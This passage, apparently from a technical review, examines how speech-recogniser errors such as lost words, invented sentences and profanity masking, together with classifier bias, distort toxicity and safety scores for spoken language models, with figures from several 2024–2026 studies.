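Mismatches between a model's text and its speech are particularly bad for a safety test because they may not be random. If they tend to occur when the model is behaving strangely, the text will be least reliable for the answers that matter most. A simple safeguard is to save the audio, run an independent speech recogniser on it, and compare its transcript with the model's own text. People could then listen to the answers where the two differ. This would still miss vocal toxicity.

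### What changed by 2026

In their 2025 survey, Arora and colleagues concluded that transcript-based toxicity tests cover only verbal toxicity, and gave Spirit LM and GPT-4o as examples. They added that researchers had not yet widely studied non-verbal toxicity, such as toxic sarcasm. The survey also shows that transcripts are common in other kinds of evaluation. For example, to test whether a spoken language model answers questions correctly, researchers usually transcribe its answers and compare them with the right ones. That is reasonable for facts, which don't depend on tone. To test whether a model responds suitably to a speaker's tone, at least one benchmark, S2S-Arena, uses human judges instead.

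OpenAI's later documents show clear progress in the prompts, but they are vague about how the company scores the answers. The announcement of GPT-Realtime-2, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), mentions classifiers that can stop a conversation that breaks the rules on harmful content. It doesn't specify whether the classifiers work on text or sound, and it gives no safety scores.

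OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) gives more detail. GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, replaced the models behind Advanced Voice Mode as the defaults in ChatGPT. Like Moshi, they can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested them on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, which addresses a weakness it had acknowledged for GPT-4o. It also wrote new prompts based on its safety policies and turned them into synthetic speech. The table compares GPT-Live-1 with the older model for paying users, and higher scores are safer.

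| Category | Older model, real prompts | GPT-Live-1, real prompts | Older model, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
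| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

OpenAI's name for these evaluations, "voice-native", describes the prompts better than the scoring. For the real recordings, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated it. The model may have received the recordings themselves or only the transcripts, which leave out the users' tone of voice. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether it scored text that the model wrote, a transcript of its speech or the sound itself, so the system card doesn't show whether OpenAI now scores more than the words.

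Hate is the category closest to toxicity, and it appears only in the synthetic test. GPT-Live-1's score of 1.00 doesn't mean that the model never produces hateful speech. If the test had 300 prompts and the model failed none of them, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but it reports that the drop in the emotional reliance score, from 0.88 to 0.82, was not statistically significant. Under an ordinary significance test, that implies at most a few hundred prompts in that category.

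The comparison also favours the new models. OpenAI built the real-prompt test around cases that the older models handled badly, and aimed the synthetic test at their likely weak points. It did not look for GPT-Live's own weak points in the same way. Scores would therefore be likely to rise somewhat even if the new models were no safer overall, although this alone probably doesn't explain a rise from 0.63 to 0.97. The company also warns that because it chose difficult prompts, the scores don't indicate how often the models fail in normal use.

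Human testers covered some risks that depend on the voice. They tried to make the models imitate people or speak in a child-like voice, and distorted the audio to see whether this weakened the safety training. OpenAI reports that its fixes held up in follow-up rounds of testing but gives no failure rates, so readers can't compare these tests with the scores in the table.

GPT-Live can also delegate harder work to another model. OpenAI left this feature on during the tests, so the scores describe GPT-Live together with OpenAI's own text models. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers in September, with *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, and GPT-Live-1.1 in November. According to 凤凰网科技's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026), a Chinese news report, developers can have the newer version pass complex tasks to a model of their choice. Some of what the user hears may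 then come from a text model that OpenAI never tested with GPT-Live, and the developer would need to rerun the safety tests on the combined system.

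## Whisper transcripts: harmful words lost and harmful words invented

When a spoken language model outputs only audio, evaluators usually transcribe its speech with Whisper. Whisper can omit or mistranscribe a harmful word, which lowers the measured toxicity, or add harmful words that nobody spoke, which raises it. Word error rate (WER) counts both kinds of mistake but poorly predicts how much either one changes a toxicity score.

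### A safety judge that reads Whisper's transcripts

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested how transcription errors affect language models that score conversations for safety. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of 3 to 10 turns. For each turn, GPT-4o wrote 40 unsafe replacements, one for every combination of eight categories and five severities, and a synthesiser read them aloud. This produced 24,000 dialogues with exactly one unsafe turn each.

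The categories are hate, harassment, violence, sexual content, self-harm, dangerous activities, deception and a general one called "overall", so the test covers more than toxicity. The mildest severity is hardly harmful, and GPT-4o's instructions describe it as a "subtle hint of negativity or slight unease".

Five people rated 160 of the dialogues using both the audio and the text. They recognised 97% of the unsafe ones, including all those at the three highest severity levels, but also marked 15% of the safe ones as unsafe. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, although raters who know they are looking for harm may find too much of it.

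Each judge gives a dialogue a score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If s₀ is the average score of the safe dialogues and sᵢ the average at severity i, then

sensitivity = the smallest of (s₀ − s₁), (s₀ − s₂), …, (s₀ − s₅)

Sensitivity here is how far the judge's average score falls between safe dialogues and the severity where the fall is smallest, which is different from recall. If safe dialogues average 0.9 and the five severities average 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.

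One of the judges was a text-only Llama model. Ivry and Watanabe gave it the correct transcripts, then transcripts from a large and a small version of Whisper.

| Transcript | WER on safe turns | WER on unsafe turns | Llama's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 0% | 0.457 |
| Whisper-Large | 1.45% | 1.95% | 0.282 |
| Whisper-Base | 3.01% | 5.27% | 0.288 |

Whisper-Large made about two errors per hundred words, and sensitivity fell by 38%. Ivry and Watanabe argue that this happens because only a few words carry the evidence of harm, and a small error can erase it. The average error rate doesn't show which words were wrong.

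That is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't fit the last row well. Whisper-Base made 2.7 times as many errors on unsafe turns as Whisper-Large, yet Llama was no less sensitive with Whisper-Base's transcripts. If each turn had 20 words and errors occurred independently, about a third of Whisper-Large's unsafe turns would contain an error, compared with two thirds of Whisper-Base's. If erased words caused the whole fall, Llama should have been much less sensitive with Whisper-Base's transcripts than with Whisper-Large's.

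Some feature that both sets of transcripts share, such as punctuation or the way they divide a conversation into turns, may therefore matter too. Ivry and Watanabe say that average WER misses changes in turn structure. Sensitivity would also fall if Llama gave safe dialogues lower scores when it read Whisper's transcripts of them. Scoring the correct transcripts again without punctuation would test whether punctuation matters.

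A difference in prompts is a less likely cause. Ivry and Watanabe gave Llama different instructions for correct transcripts and for Whisper's, but they chose each set to maximise sensitivity. Using the same instructions for both would probably have made the fall at least as large.

Whisper-Large transcribed abusive language almost as accurately as harmless language. Its word error rate was between 1.5% and 1.6% for hate, harassment, sexual content and violence, close to the rate on safe turns. The higher average for unsafe turns came mostly from "overall" (3.05%) and self-harm (2.83%). The dialogues all used clean synthetic speech, though, and results might differ for a spoken language model that produces slurred or shouted speech.

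### Judges that can hear

The other judges in the study were models that accept sound as well as text, and Whisper's errors affected them less. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with transcripts alone stayed between about 0.22 and 0.23. Audio Flamingo 3 was slightly more sensitive with Whisper-Base's transcripts (0.294) than with correct ones (0.280). Llama was far more sensitive than the other judges with correct transcripts, but only about as sensitive as Audio Flamingo with Whisper's. A ranking of judges on correct transcripts may therefore not hold for automatic ones.

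Access to sound helped some judges and not others. MERaLiON's sensitivity was highest with audio alone, at about 0.23, while Audio Flamingo's was lowest with audio alone, at 0.154. Adding sound to the transcript hardly changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity but improved how well its scores ordered the five severities. Small differences between these figures deserve little weight. For example, Audio Flamingo's sensitivity with both sound and correct transcripts was 0.280, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.221 to 0.337.

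The conference version of *LALM-as-a-Judge* concludes that sound adds evidence beyond the transcript's meaning, but that combining the two doesn't help every judge.

A judge that reacts to the sound may not be reacting to harm. GPT-4o gave each rewritten turn new words and a new emotion label, and the synthesiser received that label. An unsafe turn might therefore sound angrier than the original, and a judge that rates any angry voice as less safe would appear to detect harm. Synthesis itself shifted ratings slightly in the other direction. When Ivry and Watanabe replaced a safe turn with a synthetic version of the same words, the judges that could hear it rated the dialogue 0.014 to 0.031 points safer.

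### Rare words and unimportant words

Recognisers are far more likely to get a rare word wrong than a common one. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (2026) tested three recognisers on human recordings. One of them missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones on audiobooks, and 3.2% and 66.7% on FLEURS. Very rare words make up so little of a normal text that a recogniser can miss a third of them and still have a low word error rate.

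Many slurs and regional insults are probably rare in this sense, though common swear words are not. If so, Whisper could transcribe a model's mild swearing correctly but miss its worst hate speech. This is an inference, because *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* did not examine slurs.

The three recognisers often missed different words. On audiobooks, when one missed a word, at least one of the other two transcribed it 54% of the time. An evaluator could therefore recover some lost insults by running several recognisers and classifying every transcript. This would also collect the invented words from all of them, and it wouldn't recover the 21.6% of very rare audiobook words that all three missed.

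WER can also make a transcript look worse than it is for a particular purpose. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2024) used a classifier to predict whether people had Alzheimer's disease from their descriptions of a picture. Although the automatic transcripts had a high WER, the classifier made the same prediction from them as from human-made transcripts for 40 of 48 people. Most of the frequent errors were in words that carry little meaning on their own. Many such errors would have little effect on a toxicity classifier either, so a recogniser with a higher WER can be the better choice if it transcribes insults correctly. Bell and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they gave toxicity classifiers hand-corrected transcripts of real speech.

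### How recognisers write swear words

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often Whisper drops or softens spoken swear words. People who write captions sometimes mask or omit profanity, and Whisper may well have learned to do the same from its training data. OpenAI trained it on internet audio with transcripts of varying quality, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

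Some commercial services mask swear words deliberately:

- DeepL masks profanity automatically in the transcripts and translations from its voice product. It sometimes replaces neighbouring words too, especially in Japanese, Chinese and Thai.
- Google Cloud's *Enable profanity filtering* describes an optional filter that leaves the first letter and turns the rest into asterisks. It is off unless the user turns it on.
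- AssemblyAI's *filter profanity from transcripts* describes a similar option for live transcripts.
- Microsoft's service can mask the words, leave them as they are or remove them, according to an answer on its help forum, *list of banned or inappropriate words on speech to text and how to disable*.

A masked word no longer matches an entry in a list such as ETOX, and no classifier can detect a word that has been removed. An evaluator who doesn't check whether the recogniser masks or removes profanity could report almost none from a model that swears constantly. DeepL also warns that its recogniser can mishear names and technical terms as offensive words and mask them, so an asterisk doesn't prove that the model swore.

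Recognisers also put swear words into harmless speech. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022) examined how Google's and Amazon's recognisers transcribed children's YouTube videos. Nearly one in ten videos had at least one highly inappropriate word in one of the two transcripts. Some of these words may have been in the audio or harmless in context, but the researchers also found words that the recognisers had clearly invented. In one sentence from a popular children's channel, the recogniser got every word right except "crab".

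Amazon's recogniser attaches a confidence score to each word, and many of the taboo words scored high, so discarding low-confidence words would not have removed them. These were commercial systems from before Whisper's release, so the rates don't apply to current recognisers. But a word list would still flag any answer in which the recogniser replaced a word with a similar-sounding swear word, even if every other word was correct.

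### Accents and languages with little data

Whisper's accuracy on English varies with the speaker's first language, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* notes. If a voice product offers several accents, the same words could therefore get a different toxicity score in each.

The gaps between languages are much larger. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper large-v3 on 20 FLEURS clips in each of 58 languages. The character error rate, which is calculated like WER but with characters instead of words, was 0.01 in Spanish, Italian and Dutch, and below 0.15 in 35 of the 58 languages. It was 1.44 in Somali, 1.58 in Khmer and 1.81 in Amharic. A rate above 1 means Whisper made more errors than there were characters in the correct transcript.

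A toxicity score calculated from such transcripts has almost no connection to what the model said. It could be very low because the transcript left out the insults, or high because the garbled text happened to contain a listed word. Accurate transcription in English does not rule this out. A version of Whisper fine-tuned on Malay matched large-v3 on English audiobooks, with a word error rate of 3.5%. On the typical language in Zolkepli's test, its character error rate was 1.05, compared with 0.075 for large-v3.

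### Sentences that nobody spoke

Besides mishearing words, Whisper can add whole sentences that have no basis in the recording, which researchers call hallucinations. In the best-known study of these, *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in the spring of 2023. The recordings were interviews with 437 English speakers, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

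Koenecke and colleagues transcribed each recording twice. Invented text often changed from one run to the next, so they looked for recordings whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these by hand and found inventions in 187 recordings (1.4%) and in 312 of the roughly 26,000 transcripts (1.2%). The true share is probably higher, because this method misses inventions that were identical in both runs.

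Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the transcripts containing invented text as harmful. In some, Whisper invented an illness or a relative for the speaker, or thanked viewers as if the speaker were presenting a video. The category closest to toxicity, which covers violence, sexual innuendo and demographic stereotypes, applied to 19% of the transcripts containing invented text. In one recording, a woman's father was going to climb a tree to rescue her cat, and Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her."

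Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of recordings) than for the others (1.2%). The team suspected that pauses contributed, because silence or background noise took up 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings, compared with 15% in the rest. In a statistical model that also included age, sex and other factors, longer pauses did predict inventions, but the effect was modest. Among speakers with aphasia, pauses took up 42.4% of the time in recordings with inventions and 40.6% in those without. Longer speech also predicted inventions, even after the model accounted for pauses.

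These rates come from a version of Whisper that OpenAI soon changed. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12. They found no invented text in transcripts from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had selected these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other services, which may fail on other recordings.

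### Recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, on recordings of companies' earnings calls. They chose the recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most, and had people mark text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven recognisers invented text, in 21% to 44% of these recordings. Some transcripts with invented text had a WER as low as 6.25%, so a low error rate doesn't rule it out.

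Invented words are much rarer in transcripts of ordinary recordings. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) tested Qwen3-ASR and several other recent speech recognisers on standard benchmarks and mostly found invented words in well under 1% of samples. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports consistently low rates for two speech models on recordings from the European Parliament, but rates of up to 20% on noisier phone calls.

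The highest rates come from clips without any speech, where the correct transcript is empty. Zolkepli tested Whisper on such clips, and so did *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers.

| Audio without speech | Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Source |
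|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Mixed non-speech sounds | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Noise | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Noise | Seed-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Noise | Fun-ASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

The newer recognisers' lower rates don't prove they are better, because each study used different clips. Results vary widely even for the same version of Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes a rate of only 40.3% from an earlier study, *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The rates also depend on the counting rule. Zolkepli's figures include only output that contains words. If a stray full stop also counts, Whisper large-v3 failed on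 every clip.

Whisper's design helps explain these inventions. One part encodes the sound, and another generates text one token at a time, like a language model. Zolkepli argues that when the sound contains little usable information, the second part produces text that was common in its training data.

Most of that text is harmless. In *HALAS*, each recogniser's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of its total on average, and typical ones were "thank you", "okay" and "yeah". A toxicity classifier would flag none of these, but they can still lower a toxicity score by replacing real speech. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation systems, counts a short stock phrase as invented text when it replaces everything in a clip. If a spoken language model gives a short, abusive answer and the recogniser writes "thank you", the transcript contains no abuse for the classifier to flag.

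Evaluators can't solve the problem just by choosing a recogniser that invents less. Zolkepli compared five versions of Whisper and found that those that wrote less text over noise also tended to miss more real speech. One version trained on noise wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8%. In a toxicity test, that could mean fewer false flags but more missed insults.

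Better training can help Whisper invent fewer phrases and miss fewer spoken ones. Zolkepli added synthetic recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents to its training data, to teach it to write them only when someone says them. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech.

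A prompt can also make Whisper invent words. The prompt can list unusual words that are likely to occur, and an evaluator might include slurs to help Whisper recognise them. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* warns that such prompts often make Whisper write words that are not in the audio. Listing slurs could therefore add slurs to the transcript that nobody said and inflate the evaluator's count.

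### How each error changes a toxicity rate

In the formula for the observed rate, lost words lower recall and invented words raise the false positive rate. The table shows both effects for two imaginary models that give 10,000 answers each. The assumptions are that Whisper loses the decisive word in a quarter of toxic answers and invents text in 1.2% of answers, and that the classifier makes no mistakes of its own. The classifier is also assumed to flag 19% of the inventions, the full share that falls in Koenecke and colleagues' category of violence, innuendo and stereotypes.

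| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic answers | 200 (2%) | 20 (0.2%) |
| Toxic answers lost | 50 | 5 |
| Toxic answers flagged | 150 | 15 |
| Harmless answers flagged because of invented text | 22 | 23 |
| Observed rate | 1.72% | 0.38% |

Transcript scoring makes model A look less toxic than it is and model B look almost twice as toxic as it is. The true rates differ by a factor of 10, but the observed rates differ by a factor of only 4.5. Invented harmful words affect model B's score more because nearly all its answers are harmless. As spoken language models become safer, their transcript scores will depend more on what the recogniser invents.

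The 19% is probably too high for current recognisers, since a classifier would miss some of the harmful inventions, and newer inventions seem to be mostly stock phrases. Running a toxicity classifier on invented text would be an easy way to get a better figure, but no study described here did so.

### Silence and garbled speech from a model

Whisper could invent words more often when it transcribes spoken language models than when it transcribes people. These models can stop talking but continue to generate silence or noise, and their decoders can produce sounds that aren't words. An evaluator who sends every answer to Whisper would include this kind of audio, on which it invents words most often. This is an inference, because the studies above tested human speech, synthetic speech and recorded noise, but not failed answers from spoken language models.

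Whisper might invent text when a spoken language model gets stuck on a syllable. The closest evidence comes from Sridhar and Wu (2025), who tested Whisper on podcasts with people who stutter and found that repeated sounds caused it to invent text more than 20% of the time.

If 300 of 10,000 answers were garbled, Whisper invented text in 20% of them, and the classifier flagged 19% of those inventions, the measured toxicity rate would rise by about 0.11 percentage points. That is as large as the whole gap in ASR-ETOX scores between Spirit LM and its cascade, though Spirit LM scored lower there. A cascade with a conventional synthesiser would probably produce fewer garbled answers, so this error could make a spoken language model look more toxic than a cascade that says the same things.

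Voice-detection software can remove silence before transcription, which should prevent many of these invented words. It won't help with garbled speech that still sounds like a voice, and it may remove wordless sounds that a listener would find threatening or sexual.

Invented harmful words are also much easier to find than lost ones. For model B in the table, a listener could check the 38 flagged answers in less than an hour and find that 23 were harmless. To find the five toxic answers that Whisper lost, they would have to search through the other 9,962.

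## Corrected transcripts: separating recogniser errors from classifier bias

When transcript scoring flags a harmless answer or misses an insult, the evaluator usually can't tell whether the recogniser or the classifier caused the error. One way to find out is to correct the transcripts by hand and run the same classifier again. Errors that disappear came from the recogniser. Bell and colleagues did this with human speech from the MuTox dataset. They focused mainly on harmless clips that mention a social group, because text classifiers often mistake the mention itself for abuse.

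### Relabelling the clips

Bell and colleagues relabelled 1,954 clips in English and Spanish, with three annotators for each language, all of whom had worked on the paper. They call these clips the MuTox test set, but the number matches a smaller held-out set, which had 357 toxic clips according to the original labels. The work had three stages:

1. Each annotator listened to the clips in their language, decided whether each was toxic and noted any social groups it mentioned. Only then did they see Whisper's transcript, which they corrected if it didn't match the audio.
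2. Each annotator checked the majority vote on every clip and marked the ones they disagreed with.
3. The annotators for each language discussed the marked clips together and tried to agree on a label.

Hiding the transcript at first was a good precaution because it kept Whisper's mistakes from influencing the toxicity labels. However, the definition of a group mention was very broad. A pronoun such as "she" counted as a mention of women, so many of these clips may not be about a group.

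In the first stage, all three annotators agreed about toxicity on only 66% of clips. After the discussions, 48 clips still had no clear label. In one of them, the annotators could not tell whether a speaker who swore at people was joking. The annotators found errors in 21% of the transcripts, or about 410 clips.

### The four systems

Bell and colleagues compared a word list, a text classifier and two versions of MuTox. (They use the name MuTox-ASR for what the MuTox paper calls ASR-MuTox.)

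| System | Training data | Input when scoring a clip |
|---|---|---|
| ETOX | None (word list) | Whisper transcript |
| Detoxify | Text | Whisper transcript |
| ASR-MuTox | Text and speech | Whisper transcript |
| MuTox | Text and speech | Sound and Whisper transcript |

The last row differs from the original design. Costa-jussà and colleagues describe a classifier whose first layer fits only one embedding, of either speech or text. If Bell and colleagues gave MuTox both inputs, their comparison with ASR-MuTox shows the effect of adding sound to a transcript. If they gave it only the sound, as in the original design, the comparison shows the effect of replacing the transcript with sound.

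Bell and colleagues set the thresholds of the three networks to match the precision of ETOX. This makes precision comparable, but it doesn't make false positive rates comparable. If p is the share of toxic clips and r is recall, then

false positive rate = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

At equal precision, a classifier that finds a third as many toxic clips also has a third of the false positive rate. In the original English tests, MuTox found roughly a third as many toxic clips from sound as from transcripts, which implies false positive rates of about 7% and 20%. MuTox would therefore look better on false positives when scoring sound, even if it were no better at telling harmless mentions of a group from abuse.

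### What correcting the transcripts changed

Corrected transcripts raised the F1 scores of the text-based systems only marginally. They had little or no effect on the false positive rate for clips that mention groups. (In the published version by Bell and colleagues, the two panels of the chart are mislabelled "English" and "Spanish", but the axes show F1 and the false positive rate.)

The result for false positives makes sense, because a classifier that treats the word "gay" as a sign of abuse will do so in a perfect transcript too. A correction removes a false flag only if Whisper's mistake caused it, for example by turning a harmless word into an insult. Whisper transcribed 79% of the clips correctly, so it can't have caused the classifiers' errors on those clips.

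The F1 result is harder to interpret. Bell and colleagues don't report recall separately for the corrected transcripts, so it isn't clear how many missed insults the corrections recovered.

The MuTox team used Detoxify to choose likely toxic clips, which may also have hidden some of the recogniser's errors. If the recogniser missed the only insult in a clip, Detoxify probably did not flag that clip, so the dataset probably contains too few of the clips where correcting the transcript would help most.

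### What access to sound changed

Bell and colleagues present the false positive rates as bar charts without exact values, but they describe the pattern:

| System | False positive rate | Change when a clip mentions a group | Flagged any of the 48 unclear clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | High | Rises | Yes |
| Detoxify | Low | Falls | No |
| ASR-MuTox | High | Rises | Yes |
| MuTox | Low | Falls | No |

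They conclude that access to sound reduces bias against group mentions. The best evidence is that a group mention raised ASR-MuTox's false positive rate but lowered MuTox's. General caution about labelling clips toxic would give a classifier a low rate on all clips, but wouldn't explain why the two rates moved in opposite directions. MuTox was also the only system with both higher precision and higher recall on clips that mention groups, so it wasn't simply failing to notice those mentions.

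However, MuTox had the lowest F1 of the four systems overall. An evaluator who chose it to avoid false flags would miss many toxic answers.

Detoxify is a bigger problem for the conclusion. It receives no audio, yet it had the same pattern of false positives as MuTox. A classifier can therefore avoid this bias without sound, and Detoxify's training probably explains how. Its developers, Hanu and Thewlis, write in *Detoxify* that they trained the current multilingual model "to minimise bias". The training data include comments from a competition on unintended bias, labelled for mentions of women, Muslims, Black people and other groups. Bell and colleagues' description of the training data fits this version.

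Detoxify's F1 fell on clips that mention groups, even though its false positive rate fell too. Either it missed a larger share of the toxic clips, or toxic clips were rarer among those that mention groups.

The results for the unclear clips are weaker evidence than they seem. Bell and colleagues counted every flag on these clips as a false positive, although their annotators couldn't decide whether the clips were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Even if all 48 clips had been harmless, a classifier with a true false positive rate of 6% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

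The comparisons for single groups rest on even fewer clips. ASR-MuTox had a higher false positive rate on clips that mention women or Muslims than on clips that mention no group, but MuTox did not. Both versions had higher rates on clips that mention Black people, and still higher rates on clips that mention White people. The last result doesn't fit the usual explanation that classifiers learn to associate minorities with the abuse aimed at them. Clips that mention race may more often be about conflict, which a classifier could mistake for hostility.

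### Prompts that name a social group

HolisticBias prompts always describe a person, often as a member of a group, so many of the answers will mention the group too. If the classifier reacts to the mention, it will report toxicity that isn't there. This bias can also distort comparisons between models, because some models stay on topic more than others.

In the following invented example, 1% of each model's answers are toxic and the classifier's recall is 0.5. Its false positive rate is 4% for answers that mention a group and 1% for the rest.

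| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a group | 80% | 40% |
| Average false positive rate | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Observed toxicity rate | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Model A seems much more toxic than model B only because it mentions the group more often. B may be failing to respond to the prompt or misrecognising it. The 1.2-point difference is slightly larger than the gap MuTox found between Spirit LM and its cascade, although nobody has measured how often those two systems mentioned the group.

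Counting only added toxicity gives some protection against classifier bias. The prompt also mentions the group, so the mention may raise the scores of both prompt and answer and partly cancel out. This protection fails if the answer introduces a different group or uses a word for the group that the classifier scores as more toxic.

Newer classifiers may have the opposite problem. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four large language models as hate speech classifiers on 421 written sentence templates, filling each with seven different groups so that only the group changed. For each group, they compared the error rate with the average for the other six on the same templates. Differences in false positives largely disappeared, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups,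 and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

The models' explanations suggest a reason. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the statement about women, it described the statement as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, but described the same sentence as an attack on a protected group when it named another group. Giving the models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. A spoken language model that demeans women could therefore score better than one that demeans Muslims in the same words.

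In the Bell study, clips that mention groups also differ from other clips in other ways. The annotators noticed, for example, that many clips came from sermons and Bible passages, so the topic could explain some of the differences in false positives. Wang and Song avoid this problem by swapping the group in otherwise identical sentences. But every template names some group, so their results can't show whether a classifier reacts to mentions of groups in general.

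Some current tests avoid toxicity classifiers. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *RedVox*, had people record stereotypes, such as the claim that women are less logical than men, and asked speech models whether the claim might be true. A good answer has to talk about women, and may repeat the claim in order to reject it, so a language model, GPT-5.5, judged each answer together with the request. Its agreement with human labels on which answers were safe was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This overall figure doesn't rule out the kind of gap that Wang and Song found.

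GPT-5.5 also judged whether each answer addressed the request. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers dangerous requests, 9.9% of GPT-Realtime-2's answers were harmless only because the model had misunderstood the request. A toxicity classifier would count these as ordinary harmless answers.

### Why transcript errors had larger effects elsewhere

Correct transcripts made a much larger difference in the DeToxy study, where the recognisers had made far more errors.

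Ivry and Watanabe's results are harder to reconcile with those of Bell and colleagues, because Llama's sensitivity to unsafe dialogues fell by 38% even though Whisper-Large made few errors. At least three differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

The two studies measured different outcomes. Sensitivity is based on average scores, so it falls even if each dialogue's score moves only slightly, whereas F1 changes only when a score crosses the threshold. Bell and colleagues' clearest finding concerns false positives on group mentions, while Ivry and Watanabe measured how well a judge detects harm. Transcribing with Whisper can cause a judge to miss harm without making a classifier more biased against groups.

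The two studies also corrected the transcripts differently. Ivry and Watanabe replaced all of Whisper's transcripts with the original scripts, which may also have changed formatting such as punctuation. Bell and colleagues' annotators edited only the transcripts that were wrong and left the other 79% unchanged. If the format partly affected Llama's output, Bell and colleagues' experiment would not have shown it.

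The effect of transcription errors also depends heavily on the classifier, so results from one are a poor guide to another. Ivry and Watanabe tested more judges on transcripts alone. Switching from correct transcripts to those of Whisper-Large lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity from 0.08 to 0.015, hardly affected Qwen2.5-Omni's, and raised MiniCPM-o's from −0.127 to 0.226. With correct transcripts, MiniCPM-o had rated some unsafe dialogues as safer than the safe ones.

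### From human clips to generated speech

Bell and colleagues conclude that improving the classifier will reduce group bias more than improving transcription will. Their evidence supports this for English and Spanish, but they warn that it may not hold for languages that recognisers transcribe less accurately. They describe the study as exploratory and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

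The clips were 2 to 8 seconds of human speech, often cut off mid-thought. A spoken language model's answer can be much longer, which gives the classifier more context but Whisper more chances to make a mistake. Generated speech can also contain garbled syllables or long silences, where Whisper may transcribe words that were not spoken. The recogniser could therefore cause a larger share of the errors in generated speech than it did in these clips.

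Evaluators could test this by repeating the experiment on a spoken language model's answers. Bell and colleagues' annotators spent 30 to 45 seconds on each clip, so 1,000 answers of similar length would take one person roughly 8 to 13 hours. A sample of that size would give a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate before and after correction. The estimate of recall would be much less precise, because if 2% of the answers were toxic, the sample would contain only about 20 toxic ones.

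## ToxiAlert-Bench: toxicity in the voice when the words are harmless

A sarcastic tone can make a compliment toxic. In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who tells a voice assistant, "It looks like you've outdone yourself with these answers!", which is praise in a sincere voice but an insult in a sarcastic one. "See you tomorrow" can be a friendly goodbye, or a threat if someone says it slowly and coldly. A text classifier gives both readings of each sentence the same score, and it can't score a sexual moan because a moan has no words.

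Ba and colleagues built ToxiAlert-Bench because public datasets of toxic speech contain few clips in which the voice is toxic but the words are harmless. It has 32,561 English clips totaling about 61 hours. Each label records whether the toxicity is in the words, the voice or both.

| Where the toxicity is | Clips | Share of toxic clips |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 6,953 | 42.8% |
| Voice only | 6,728 | 41.4% |
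| Both | 2,551 | 15.7% |
| Nowhere (safe) | 16,329 | |

### The most that transcript scoring could find

A perfect text classifier with perfect transcripts would find every clip with toxic words and none of the others:

maximum recall = (6,953 + 2,551) / 16,232 = 0.586

Transcript scoring could therefore find at most about 59% of the toxic clips, because about 41% are toxic only in the voice. This limit reflects how Ba and colleagues composed the dataset, not how often people or models speak this way. They wanted many examples of vocal toxicity, so they made most of them with a speech synthesiser. Their appendix gives the totals:

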